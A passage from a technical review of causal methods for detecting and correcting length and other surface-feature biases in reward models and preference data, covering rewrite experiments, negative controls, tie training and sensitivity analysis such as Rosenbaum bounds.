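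They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. The naive estimate changed greatly as they increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data. Both rewrite estimates were near zero, but the single-rewrite one drifted downwards.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with a model that NCSOFT designed to reduce FsfairX's biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

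That suggestion about length bias is slightly too strong, because the right effect of length is not necessarily zero. RATE measures how a rewrite changes a reward model's score, not how it would change annotators' judgments. A small positive effect could still be too large if people dislike padding.

The assumption about unintended changes is also harder to satisfy for length. A rewriter often adds details to lengthen an answer and drops some to shorten it. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and RATE counts the value of the details as an effect of length.

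### Reward models and people on the same rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added the missing human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used RATE's double rewrites to add one of five features to responses: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork data and of three language models acting as judges.

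The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models' preference for lists therefore mostly matched what readers wanted, though it would look like a serious bias if the benchmark were indifference. Reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, while the language-model judges favoured it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.

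These annotators did not reward padding, which matters for the choice of causal diagram. But the majority figure overstates how much they disliked it. Agreement on length was so low that only about one in six of the decided pairs can have been unanimous. If annotators were as divided on the pairs the longer version won as on those the shorter version won, about 43% of individual votes went to the longer version.

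The study also asked annotators to justify each choice in detail in writing and warned that it would reject careless submissions. People who usually skim and take length as a sign of effort would probably behave differently under those conditions. The result is therefore better evidence about considered preferences than about the labels in an ordinary dataset. The authors did the annotation for vagueness because it needed specialist knowledge.

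The rewrites had flaws too. The paper's sample length rewrite adds examples (jogging and cycling), a recommended daily duration and a mention of cortisol to a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. The appendix also prints an instruction to remove flattery where it should print the one for removing structure. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used it, their structure comparison did not isolate structure.

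### New training pairs with assumed labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. In terms of the 1,000 pairs, this adds to the smaller group, where the shorter response is better. No annotator judged the new pairs. The assumed label is fairly safe when the rewrite adds only padding, because the rejected response had already lost without it. It is less safe when the rewrite adds useful information to a response that lost narrowly.

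They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, sometimes adding a few hundred ordinary pairs, and measured the change in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models favour it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
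| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average RewardBench scores barely changed. The method worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, it made the reward models choose long versions less often, but zero is well within the interval for the change in disagreement with people. A reward model can choose the longer version as often as people do and still choose it in the wrong cases. The structure row shows the risk of assuming labels. The new pairs always labelled the structured response as worse, although people like structure, and the estimated disagreement went up.

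Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built a much larger set. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 variants. Half of the variants kept the content of a response and changed its length by adding or removing filler, repetition and similar material. The other half kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting facts.

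To find length bias, they scored the pairs with a reference reward model. If it scored the long response $A$ above the short response $B$, they replaced one response with variants of a different length and checked whether the ranking reversed. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the variants reversed the ranking, which happened in 47% of pairs. The retraining data then included pairs in which $B$ was preferred to $A'$, a version of $A$ cut to the length of $B$. It also included pairs in which each original response was preferred to a variant of the same length with altered content.

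A reversal shows that length contributed to the score, but not that $B$ has the better content. If $A$ is accurate and $B$ is not, the new pair teaches the reward model to prefer an inaccurate answer to an accurate one of the same length. This error is likely in this sample because the dataset's own labels favoured the longer response in every pair, so the new label usually ranks the rejected response above a shortened version of the chosen one. That ranking is correct only if the chosen response originally won because of its length and not its fuller content.

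The other labels are doubtful too. One technique for altering content was to elaborate with examples, which can improve an answer. A classifier classified about 99% of the rewrites as having preserved or changed the meaning as intended, but Kim and colleagues had trained it on those same rewrites, using the intended result as the correct answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pairs whose preferred response is much shorter |
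|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Retrained on rewrites | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The strong preference for length disappeared after retraining, but the model's accuracy fell to chance level. In ordinary chat comparisons, the retrained model scored 49.1%, compared with 71.8% for the standard model. Kim and colleagues nonetheless present the last column as a large gain in robustness.

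The language models trained against these rewards did better than that would suggest. Two versions won 36–37% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons with a Llama 2 model, compared with 19% for the standard reward, and their answers were about half as long. The uncorrected win rate rose less, from 28.5% to 31–33%. A reward that only stopped a small model from rambling might be enough to produce these gains. With a Llama 3 model as the reference, the uncorrected advantage was only about one percentage point.

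### Rewriting quality instead of length

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the features that should matter. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to list the quality attributes relevant to each prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness. The model then degrades a good answer along one attribute, or improves a bad one, and CROME labels the better version as preferred. These labels are easier to defend, because introducing a factual error does make an answer worse. CROME also trains on pairs labeled as ties, in which both answers are matched with an unrelated question. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

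The table shows results for 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward models trained on UltraFeedback. They read both responses together instead of scoring each one separately. The last three columns give AlpacaEval results for language models trained with DPO on each reward model's labels.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length |
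|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 67.7% | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| ODIN | – | – | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| CROME | 87.8% | 83.2% | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

A reward model that simply favoured short answers would also do well in the second column, but it probably wouldn't gain 6.6 points on RewardBench as a whole. Some of these short correct answers are probably refusals of dangerous requests, since CROME's largest gain was in safety. CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench was smaller, at 2.0 points, with reward models that score each response separately.

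Srivastava and colleagues tested their two rewriters as judges on RewardBench. The reward models trained on the rewrites scored 2.9 and 2.2 points higher than the rewriters themselves, so the gains do not come only from copying the rewriter's judgement. Training on rewrites that changed five surface features, including length and formatting, gave much worse results than training on rewrites that changed quality.

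But with CROME, the language model's answers were only 4% shorter than with the standard reward model. The rewrites may be part of the reason. In one published example, the language model makes an answer about global warming more accurate by expanding it, so the winning version is also longer. The method also includes the opposite case, in which the more concise version wins.

In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that surface features are not consequences of quality, which rules out the mediator diagram. They also explain that paraphrases make unreliable tie pairs because a rewriter that changes the style may accidentally change the content, and because paraphrases don't cover the range of styles that a reward model will later have to score.

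### Writing the desired length into the prompt

When a prompt specifies a length, length is part of what the user asked for. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds length instructions to an existing preference dataset and uses the result to train a reward model or to run DPO. The training is meant to teach the model to separate what a response says from whether its length follows the instruction, rather than to ignore length.

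The labels for this kind of pair are unusually reliable because a program can count words and check a limit. But these pairs cover only prompts that mention length. If a user asks how to renew a passport and gives no limit, training on instructions like "use 150 words" doesn't help the reward model predict whether she wants 80 words or 300.

Cai and colleagues also use rewrites to build a fairer test. In their original test data, the chosen response was longer in 59.8% of pairs, so a model could score nearly 60% by always picking the longer response. They used GPT-4o to turn each pair into two, one with the chosen response longer and one with the rejected response longer, while trying to keep the meaning of both. A model that relied only on length would score 50% on the new test. Most of the ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on it. The test assumes that the original winner would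 win at either length, which may be false if a rewrite cuts the part that readers liked.

### Features that cannot change alone

Better rewriters will make fewer accidental changes, but some features cannot be changed without changing the content. Making "this is probably safe" sound more confident changes the claim, and a mathematical proof with half its steps removed is a different proof. Reber and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they changed the sentiment of neutral text. One rewrite turned a question about folding clothes to the same size into a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

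Sometimes the rewriter replaces the response altogether. One original response asked the user to explain the phrase "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o explained what the service does instead. The second rewrite was also an explanation, so the comparison between the two rewrites was still fair, but it no longer concerned a request for clarification. An average over thousands of texts cannot reveal such cases, so someone has to read a sample.

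### Using fresh labels to check an adjustment

Training on rewrites requires thousands of labels, so researchers assume the labels rather than collect them from people. Checking an observational adjustment requires only a few hundred, which people can supply.

To create the 1,000 pairs, the developer would rewrite each response in a sample twice, so that both versions had been through the rewriter. The length differences should resemble those in the original data, because tripling an answer's length is a different treatment from adding a sentence. A checker would discard pairs in which the facts had changed. The original annotators, or people recruited in the same way, would then judge the rest under the original instructions and time pressure. Mixing the rewrites with ordinary pairs would make the padding less conspicuous.

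The common-cause and mediator diagrams both predict that the padded version will win 50% of the time, and the labeller diagram predicts 64%. With 400 judgements on separate pairs, the 95% margin is about 5 points, which is small enough to tell these predictions apart. A result near 50% would mean that the regression's length bonus of 0.59 came from clarity or fuller content, and subtracting it would penalise good answers. A result of 57% would imply a bonus of 0.28, which the developer could subtract instead of 0.59. She should calculate the bonus from individual votes, since majority votes exaggerate a weak preference.

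The same 400 judgements would expose errors in measured quality. When a fact-checker marked 20% of the pairs wrongly, the regression estimated the length bonus at 0.89. The estimate from the rewrites doesn't use those marks and would have a standard error of about 0.10, so a true bonus of 0.59 would be clearly distinguishable from 0.89. The check would apply only to the sampled prompts and the kind of padding the rewriter produces. If legal and baking questions call for different corrections, each type needs its own sample.

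Bharadwaj and colleagues got very different results from existing training pairs and from rewritten responses. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. When they added jargon by rewriting, the response with jargon won 20.9% of the time. Structured responses won 65.5% of the time in the training pairs and close to 90% in the rewrites. The prompts and annotators differed, and the rewrites made each feature more obvious than it usually is, so neither gap measures confounding alone. Still, a developer who used only the training pairs would have concluded that people mildly like jargon.

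## Negative controls: comparisons that quality cannot explain

When two responses differ in length, a difference in quality can usually explain part of the result. A negative control rules out this explanation by using a comparison in which the effect under study must be zero, so any effect that still appears must come from something else.

### The method in epidemiology

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised negative controls among epidemiologists in 2010. In one of their examples, older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to die or to enter hospital with pneumonia, but they may also have been healthier to begin with. To check, researchers repeated the analysis with hospital admissions for injuries, which a flu vaccine can't prevent. Vaccinated people had fewer of those too, so some of the apparent protection probably came from their better health.

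Injury is a negative-control outcome in this example. A negative-control exposure would replace the flu vaccine with something like a tetanus booster, which should not prevent flu deaths. If people with a recent booster also had fewer flu deaths, their general health would be the likely reason.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for a negative control outcome in *Negative controls and how to use them*. The exposure must not affect the control outcome, and the suspected bias must affect the control outcome as it affects the real one. Eye colour would meet the first condition, but it would not reveal bias from frailty, because frailty doesn't change eye colour. No data can confirm the second condition, so the analyst has to argue for it. In a review of 184 papers that Bots and colleagues cite, only 4.3% explained why they expected the control to share the bias.

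A zero result can also mean that the sample was too small or that two biases cancelled out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) also warn in *Negative controls* that a nonzero result can be misleading, because a control can pick up a bias, such as measurement error, that doesn't affect the main comparison.

### From detecting bias to correcting it

One control can reveal a bias. With both a control outcome and a control exposure, an analyst can sometimes estimate its size and remove it. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, cover methods of this kind. Statisticians call the general approach proximal causal inference, because it uses the two controls as proxies for a confounder that nobody has measured. The analyst looks for a function $b$, the confounding bridge, that depends on the confounder in the same way as the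 outcome does:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, X = x] = \mathbb{E}[b(Z, x) \mid U, X = x]$$

Here $X$ is the exposure, $Y$ the outcome, $U$ the unmeasured confounder and $Z$ the control outcome. The control exposure, $W$, makes it possible to find $b$ without observing $U$.

For example, in the 1,000 pairs, let $X$ be whether a response is the longer one, $Y$ whether it wins, and $U$ whether it is accurate, which the analyst can no longer observe. Two fact-checkers work independently, and each marks the wrong response as accurate in 20% of pairs. If length doesn't influence the checkers, the first checker's mark can serve as $Z$. The second checker's mark doesn't influence the vote or the first checker, so it can serve as $W$.

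Longer responses win 46 points more often than shorter ones, and the first checker marks them accurate 36 points more often. To convert marks into wins, the analyst compares responses in the same length group that the second checker marked differently. Those the second checker marked accurate win 15.4 points more often, and the first checker marks them accurate 26.5 points more often. Only accuracy can produce both differences, so each point in the first checker's marks corresponds to 0.58 points in wins. The 36-point difference therefore accounts for 21 points of wins, which leaves 25 for length. Double machine learning gave the same figure with perfect marks. Ordinary adjustment for one checker's marks would have left 40.

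The correction is exact here because length adds 25 points whether or not a response is accurate. The correction also requires the two checkers to make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake length for accuracy, their agreement looks like evidence of accuracy. *JABER* (2026) describes this problem for AI judges. A second judge may approve a label because it shares the first one's preference for length, so two approvals are not independent confirmation.

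### Three designs for preference data

No published study appears to have applied a named negative-control outcome to preference labels, although some experiments come close. The fact-checker calculation and the designs below are extrapolations from epidemiology. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that annotators' stress while they work is a hidden influence on their labels and proposes an audit for it, but reports no results yet.

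**Correctness ratings on equally correct pairs.** A developer collects pairs that experts have verified as equally correct and asks ordinary annotators which response is more correct. The longer response should win half the time. If it wins 60% of the time, some factor other than correctness is affecting the annotators' ratings, and it may affect their preferences too. That factor could be length, or clarity if the longer responses happen to be clearer. The control could also fail because annotators take "correct" to mean "complete", or because the experts missed errors in the longer responses. A result of 50% wouldn't show that the preference labels are free of these influences, since people looking for errors probably read more carefully than people picking a favourite.

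A negative control can use a feature that should not matter to annotators. In the common-cause diagram, the stronger model writes longer and clearer responses, and annotators reward the clarity. Suppose that this model also tends to use curly quotation marks while the weaker one uses straight ones, a difference annotators surely don't care about. If responses with curly quotation marks still win more often at the same accuracy and length, some other trait of the stronger model is affecting annotators' choices, and the length coefficient probably includes part of that trait's effect too. The control works only if the feature is related to the suspected confounder. A randomly assigned feature, such as which response appears on the left, can reveal that annotators favour one side, but it can't reveal confounding. For the same reason, Reber and colleagues had to add typos only to reviews beginning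 with a vowel for their test with opening vowels to work.

**Responses scored against the wrong prompt.** If a reward model scores two answers about tax as replies to a question about pasta, neither answers the question. *RRM* suggests using such comparisons to estimate how much of a preference is unrelated to the prompt. If the longer answer usually wins, the reward model rewards length, or something correlated with it, even when the content is useless. But the responses can still differ in quality. A clear, accurate paragraph about tax is better writing than a muddled one, and a short request for clarification may suit the pasta question better than either. Finding no preference for longer answers also doesn't rule out length bias, because a reward model could reward length only in relevant answers.

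### How annotators judged confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran something close to the wrong-prompt design with people. Crowdworkers checked language models' news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. To test whether the crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers showed some responses with another response's prompt. The crowdworkers rated these below the properly matched response over 97% of the time.

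Swapping the prompt can't add a false statement to a response or make it contradict itself, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped responses, though their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick overall impression, which then affects their judgement of each error. The factual-error and self-contradiction ratings serve as negative-control outcomes, although the paper doesn't use that term. The extra factual errors could also arise because annotators can check a news summary against the article in the prompt only if it is the right article, but this would not explain the extra self-contradictions.

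If annotators rate longer answers as more correct because they are longer, their correctness ratings already contain some of the length bias. An analyst who uses those ratings to adjust for quality in a regression will then attribute part of the bias to quality and underestimate the effect of length.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously or assertively and hid this instruction from the annotators. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table excludes refusals.

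| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. This isn't a strict negative control, because the tone may have changed the true error rate. For example, cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages are also consistent with very small samples, 6 of 48 cautious responses and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the higher error rate they found in assertive responses could be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain why crowdworkers missed about 90% of the errors in assertive responses and fewer than half of those in cautious ones. The researchers knew what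 they were testing, so it would be worth repeating the study with independent experts.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether annotators reward a confident tone or see good answers as more confident. Comparing pairs of answers verified as equally correct, one confident and one cautious, would help to settle that.

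In the study, annotators who had just checked a response for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than other annotators' scores did. A developer should therefore collect control ratings and preferences from different people. Using different people makes it less certain that the two groups share the same bias, so the developer should recruit both from the same pool.

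### Mismatched pairs as training data

*RRM* also uses wrong-prompt comparisons to train a reward model. For each prompt, the method combines the two original responses with four from two other randomly chosen examples, which makes 14 new pairs. In eight of them, only one response belongs to the prompt, and it is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither response belongs, so the pair is labeled a tie and the reward model should give each response a 50% chance of winning. These six work like negative controls, because any preference between the two irrelevant responses adds to the loss. Srivastava and colleagues train CROME on similar tie pairs.

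The researchers started from about 700,000 preference pairs. They took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model was off by at least 20 percentage points. In total, they trained on 2.4 million pairs. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO on each reward model's labels. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length in characters | MT-Bench |
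|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM without tie pairs | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

RRM clearly improved on the standard reward model, but the tie pairs contributed almost nothing. Most of the gain must have come from the pairs with one relevant response, which train the reward model to use the prompt and also balance length. The chosen response was longer in around 60% of the original pairs, and adding these pairs brought the share closer to half. In that respect, RRM resembles length balancing that adds pairs instead of discarding them.

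The tie pairs may have had so little effect because irrelevant answers are easy to recognise. A reward model can learn to score them equally without changing how it ranks relevant ones. *RRM* nonetheless includes a proof that training on the combined data removes any effect of surface features on the preference. That conclusion is too strong, because the original pairs remain in the training data, and so does any preference for length in their labels.

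RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### Tie training

A tie pair can also contain two good answers to the same prompt. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO comes to rely on surface features and use such pairs to reduce that reliance. For one quality feature $c$ and one surface feature $s$, their formula for the weight that DPO gives the surface feature becomes

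$$\theta_s \approx \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\sigma_{cc}\,\sigma_{ss} - \sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences between the winner and the loser, and each $\sigma$ is the average product of two such differences. The approximation holds while the model's preferences are still weak.

The formula contains two channels. In the first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, winners are longer on average, so $\mu_s$ isn't zero. In the second, correlation leakage, better responses tend to be longer, so $\sigma_{cs}$ isn't zero and some of the credit for quality goes to length. They prove that if either channel is present, DPO will generally give length some weight, even with unlimited data. They also divide the error after deployment into two parts. More data of the same kind shrinks one part, but not the part that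 comes from a change in how length and quality are related.

The formula can give a length bonus of zero even when both channels are present. In the 1,000 pairs, with each difference coded as +1 or −1, $\mu_c$ is 0.50, $\mu_s$ is 0.46 and $\sigma_{cs}$ is 0.60. The formula gives a length bonus of 0.50, close to the 0.59 from the full fit. If the accurate response instead won 75% of the time at either length, the longer response would still win 65% of pairs, so $\mu_s$ would be 0.30 and both channels would be present. But the numerator would be 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50, which is zero, so the formula would give no length bonus.

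The channels cancel because annotators in this example respond only to accuracy and the model can measure accuracy exactly. This exception matters because Moya and colleagues assume that surface features don't affect human preferences. Under that assumption, DPO rewards length only if length correlates with quality and also helps to predict some part of the labels that the model's other features miss, such as the effect of clarity.

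Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features, and labels the winner at random. The DPO loss itself doesn't change. If the model favours one response in a tie pair by a margin $m$, its average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest when $m$ is zero. At a margin of 1, for instance, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the model and 1.31 if it doesn't. The average is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for an indifferent model. Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues show that the weight on surface features shrinks to at most

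$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size, where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the surface features vary in ordinary pairs and in tie pairs. If 30% of the data are tie pairs and their surface features vary five times as much, the limit is 32%.

Adding tie pairs to the 1,000 pairs, each with one longer response, has this effect on a Bradley–Terry fit:

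| Tie pairs added | Accuracy bonus | Length bonus | Longer response beats an equally good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 55% |

More tie pairs would bring the length bonus closer to zero but never below it. Balancing length against the label, however, turned the bonus into a penalty of 0.40. Tie training also doesn't require the developer to choose a causal diagram, since two equally good responses should get equal scores under any diagram. But the responses must be equal in everything that matters. If the developer checks only accuracy, and the longer responses are also clearer, tie training will teach the model to ignore clarity.

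Moya and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They first trained a small neural network and tested it on pairs in which the correlation between quality and surface features was reversed. Accuracy rose from about 25% to about 70% when tie pairs made up 25% of the training data. They then trained a small Llama model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and lobby size, were correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it.

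| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With tie pairs | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The improvement is large and does not reduce performance on familiar data. Oddly, though, the model with tie pairs did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. A model that still relied on the irrelevant details would do worst on the reversed test, so the test sets probably differ in some other way too. Moya and colleagues say the method still needs broader evaluation on natural preference data, where nobody can specify in advance which responses are equally good.

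### Who decides that two responses are equal

The most serious objection to tie training is that the people or models who produced the biased labels may also judge which pairs are ties. Such ties are the easiest to collect, because many annotation schemes already let annotators declare them. If annotators give the longer response a bonus of 0.59, they will call a pair a tie when the shorter response is better by 0.59.

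A model that has learned the annotators' preferences exactly has zero margin on pairs they declare tied, so training on those pairs changes nothing. If the annotators favor longer responses, a model with no length bias would score the shorter response in a tied pair higher, and training would push it to reward length. Declared ties can therefore reduce a model's reliance on features the annotators ignore, but not on features they like.

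The researchers reply that tie training is for models that learn the wrong lesson from sound labels, and isn't meant to repair labels that reward the wrong thing. It can't make a model better than the best judgement available. But if the ties are checked more carefully than the ordinary labels, tie training can reduce the model's reliance on whatever misled the quicker judges.

This is a reasonable answer for a developer who can pay experts to check some pairs but not the whole dataset. The checks don't have to show that the two responses are exactly equal, since Moya and colleagues used approximate ties in their neural-network and hotel experiments. Errors are more harmful when they tend to run in one direction. If the longer response in a supposed tie is usually slightly better, random labels will teach the model to undervalue whatever makes it better.

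### Choosing which ties to use

Expert checks are expensive, so it helps to know which ties are worth having. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the observation that a tie pair teaches a model nothing if the model is already indifferent. When a pair enters training with both possible labels, its average push on the surface weights is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

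where $m$ is the model's margin and $d$ is the difference in surface features. The push is zero when the margin is zero and levels off when the margin is large.

They compare two ways of choosing pairs. The first estimates each pair's influence, meaning how much training on it would reduce reliance on surface features once the other weights have adjusted. This requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The second picks the pairs with the largest margins, which requires only running the model on the pairs. Under simplifying assumptions about how the ties vary, the researchers prove that the second method is the best choice when only the margins are known.

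One way to measure reliance in a language model is to take the average squared margin on a separate set of ties. This is close to a negative control, since the margin on a true tie should be zero. But it tests the trained model, so it can't show whether the annotators were biased.

The experiments used the hotel task and a new one in which a safe response competed with an unsafe one. Safe responses usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The researchers made ties by replacing the irrelevant details of the better hotel or deleting the emojis from the safe response. With 500 tie pairs, the small Llama model reached these accuracies when the correlation was reversed:

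| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, while on emojis it took 500 selected ties to do so. The method that needs less compute did about as well as the influence estimates on hotels and better on emojis.

Selecting by margin could work much less well on natural data, because a good model should also have a large margin on false ties, where one response really is better. Suppose that a pool of 10,000 supposed ties contains 500 false ones, and that the model has a large margin on half of those and on 5% of the true ties. Selecting every pair with a large margin would give 250 false ties and 475 true ones, raising the share of false ties from 5% to 34%. The hotel and emoji tasks couldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers constructed the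 ties by changing only details that didn't affect quality. A developer with natural data should have experts recheck the selected pairs before training on them, which in this example would mean checking 725 pairs instead of 10,000.

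## Sensitivity analysis: how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be

Adjustment can remove only the influence of measured features. Suppose a developer finds 200 preference pairs in which the two responses are equally accurate and identically formatted. The longer response wins 125 of them, or 62.5%, which suggests that annotators like length. But they might ignore length and care about completeness, which nobody recorded. If the more complete response is the longer one in 75% of pairs, and wins 75% of the time whatever its length, then the longer response will win 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

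Both explanations predict the same counts, however many pairs there are. The developer could pay experts to rate completeness and match on that too, but the same doubt would then apply to clarity or tone. Negative controls can expose some hidden causes, but only those that also affect the control. A sensitivity analysis leaves the hidden cause unmeasured and calculates how strong it would have to be to account for the result.

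The idea goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. As Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) recount in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer only because of some hidden factor, that factor would need at least a ninefold association with smoking, and nobody had found such a factor.

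### Rosenbaum's bounds for matched pairs

If matching has removed all bias, the two responses in a pair are equally likely to be the longer one. Rosenbaum (1987), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies*, allows hidden traits to upset this balance and shows how the conclusion changes as the imbalance grows. Suppose length has no effect, so that one response in each pair would win at either length. A bound $\Gamma$ limits the chance that this response is also the longer one:

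$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \;\le\; P(\text{winner is the longer response}) \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ the chance is exactly 50%, and with $\Gamma = 2$ it can be as high as 67%. The analyst then repeats the usual significance test with the least favourable chance that the bound allows. For the 200 pairs this is a sign test, and the largest possible p-value is

$$p_{\max} = \sum_{k=125}^{200} \binom{200}{k} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{200-k}$$

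| $\Gamma$ | Highest win rate for the longer response if length has no effect | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 0.0003 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 0.003 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.014 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 0.26 |

The result stops being significant at the one-sided 5% level when $\Gamma$ is about 1.3. Completeness would reach that bound if annotators always chose the more complete response and it was the longer one in 56.5% of pairs. The second condition is easy to meet because covering more points usually takes more words.

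The first condition is too strict, since annotators sometimes choose the less complete response. Let the more complete response be longer with odds $\Lambda$ and win with odds $\Delta$. If length has no effect, the odds that the longer response wins are

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}$$

If the more complete response is longer in 80% of pairs, it needs to win only 61% of the time to bring $\Gamma$ to 1.3. To account for all 125 wins by the longer response, it would have to win 71% of the time. Both win rates are plausible, so the 200 pairs are weak evidence that annotators reward length itself, though they aren't evidence that length has no effect.

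A larger dataset raises the critical $\Gamma$ only up to a limit. With the same 62.5% win rate, it rises to 1.54 with 2,000 pairs and 1.63 with 20,000, but it can never exceed 1.67, the odds of 62.5% against 37.5%. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, calls this kind of limit the design sensitivity. *An exact adaptive test* adds that, in a sense, large observational studies are more susceptible to hidden bias than small ones. In a very large dataset, even a slight bias can produce a significant result.

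The choice of test also affects the critical $\Gamma$. In one simulated setting with 500 matched pairs, *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) found that, after allowing for hidden bias, a standard rank test had a 2% chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 87% for a better-chosen test. Those tests require the size of each difference, so developers who discard the strength of each preference may lose some of the robustness their data could support.

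### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce the question to one number. They start from a risk ratio, the outcome's frequency in the treated group divided by its frequency in the untreated group. A hidden confounder can inflate this ratio by a factor of at most

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD}\; RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1}$$

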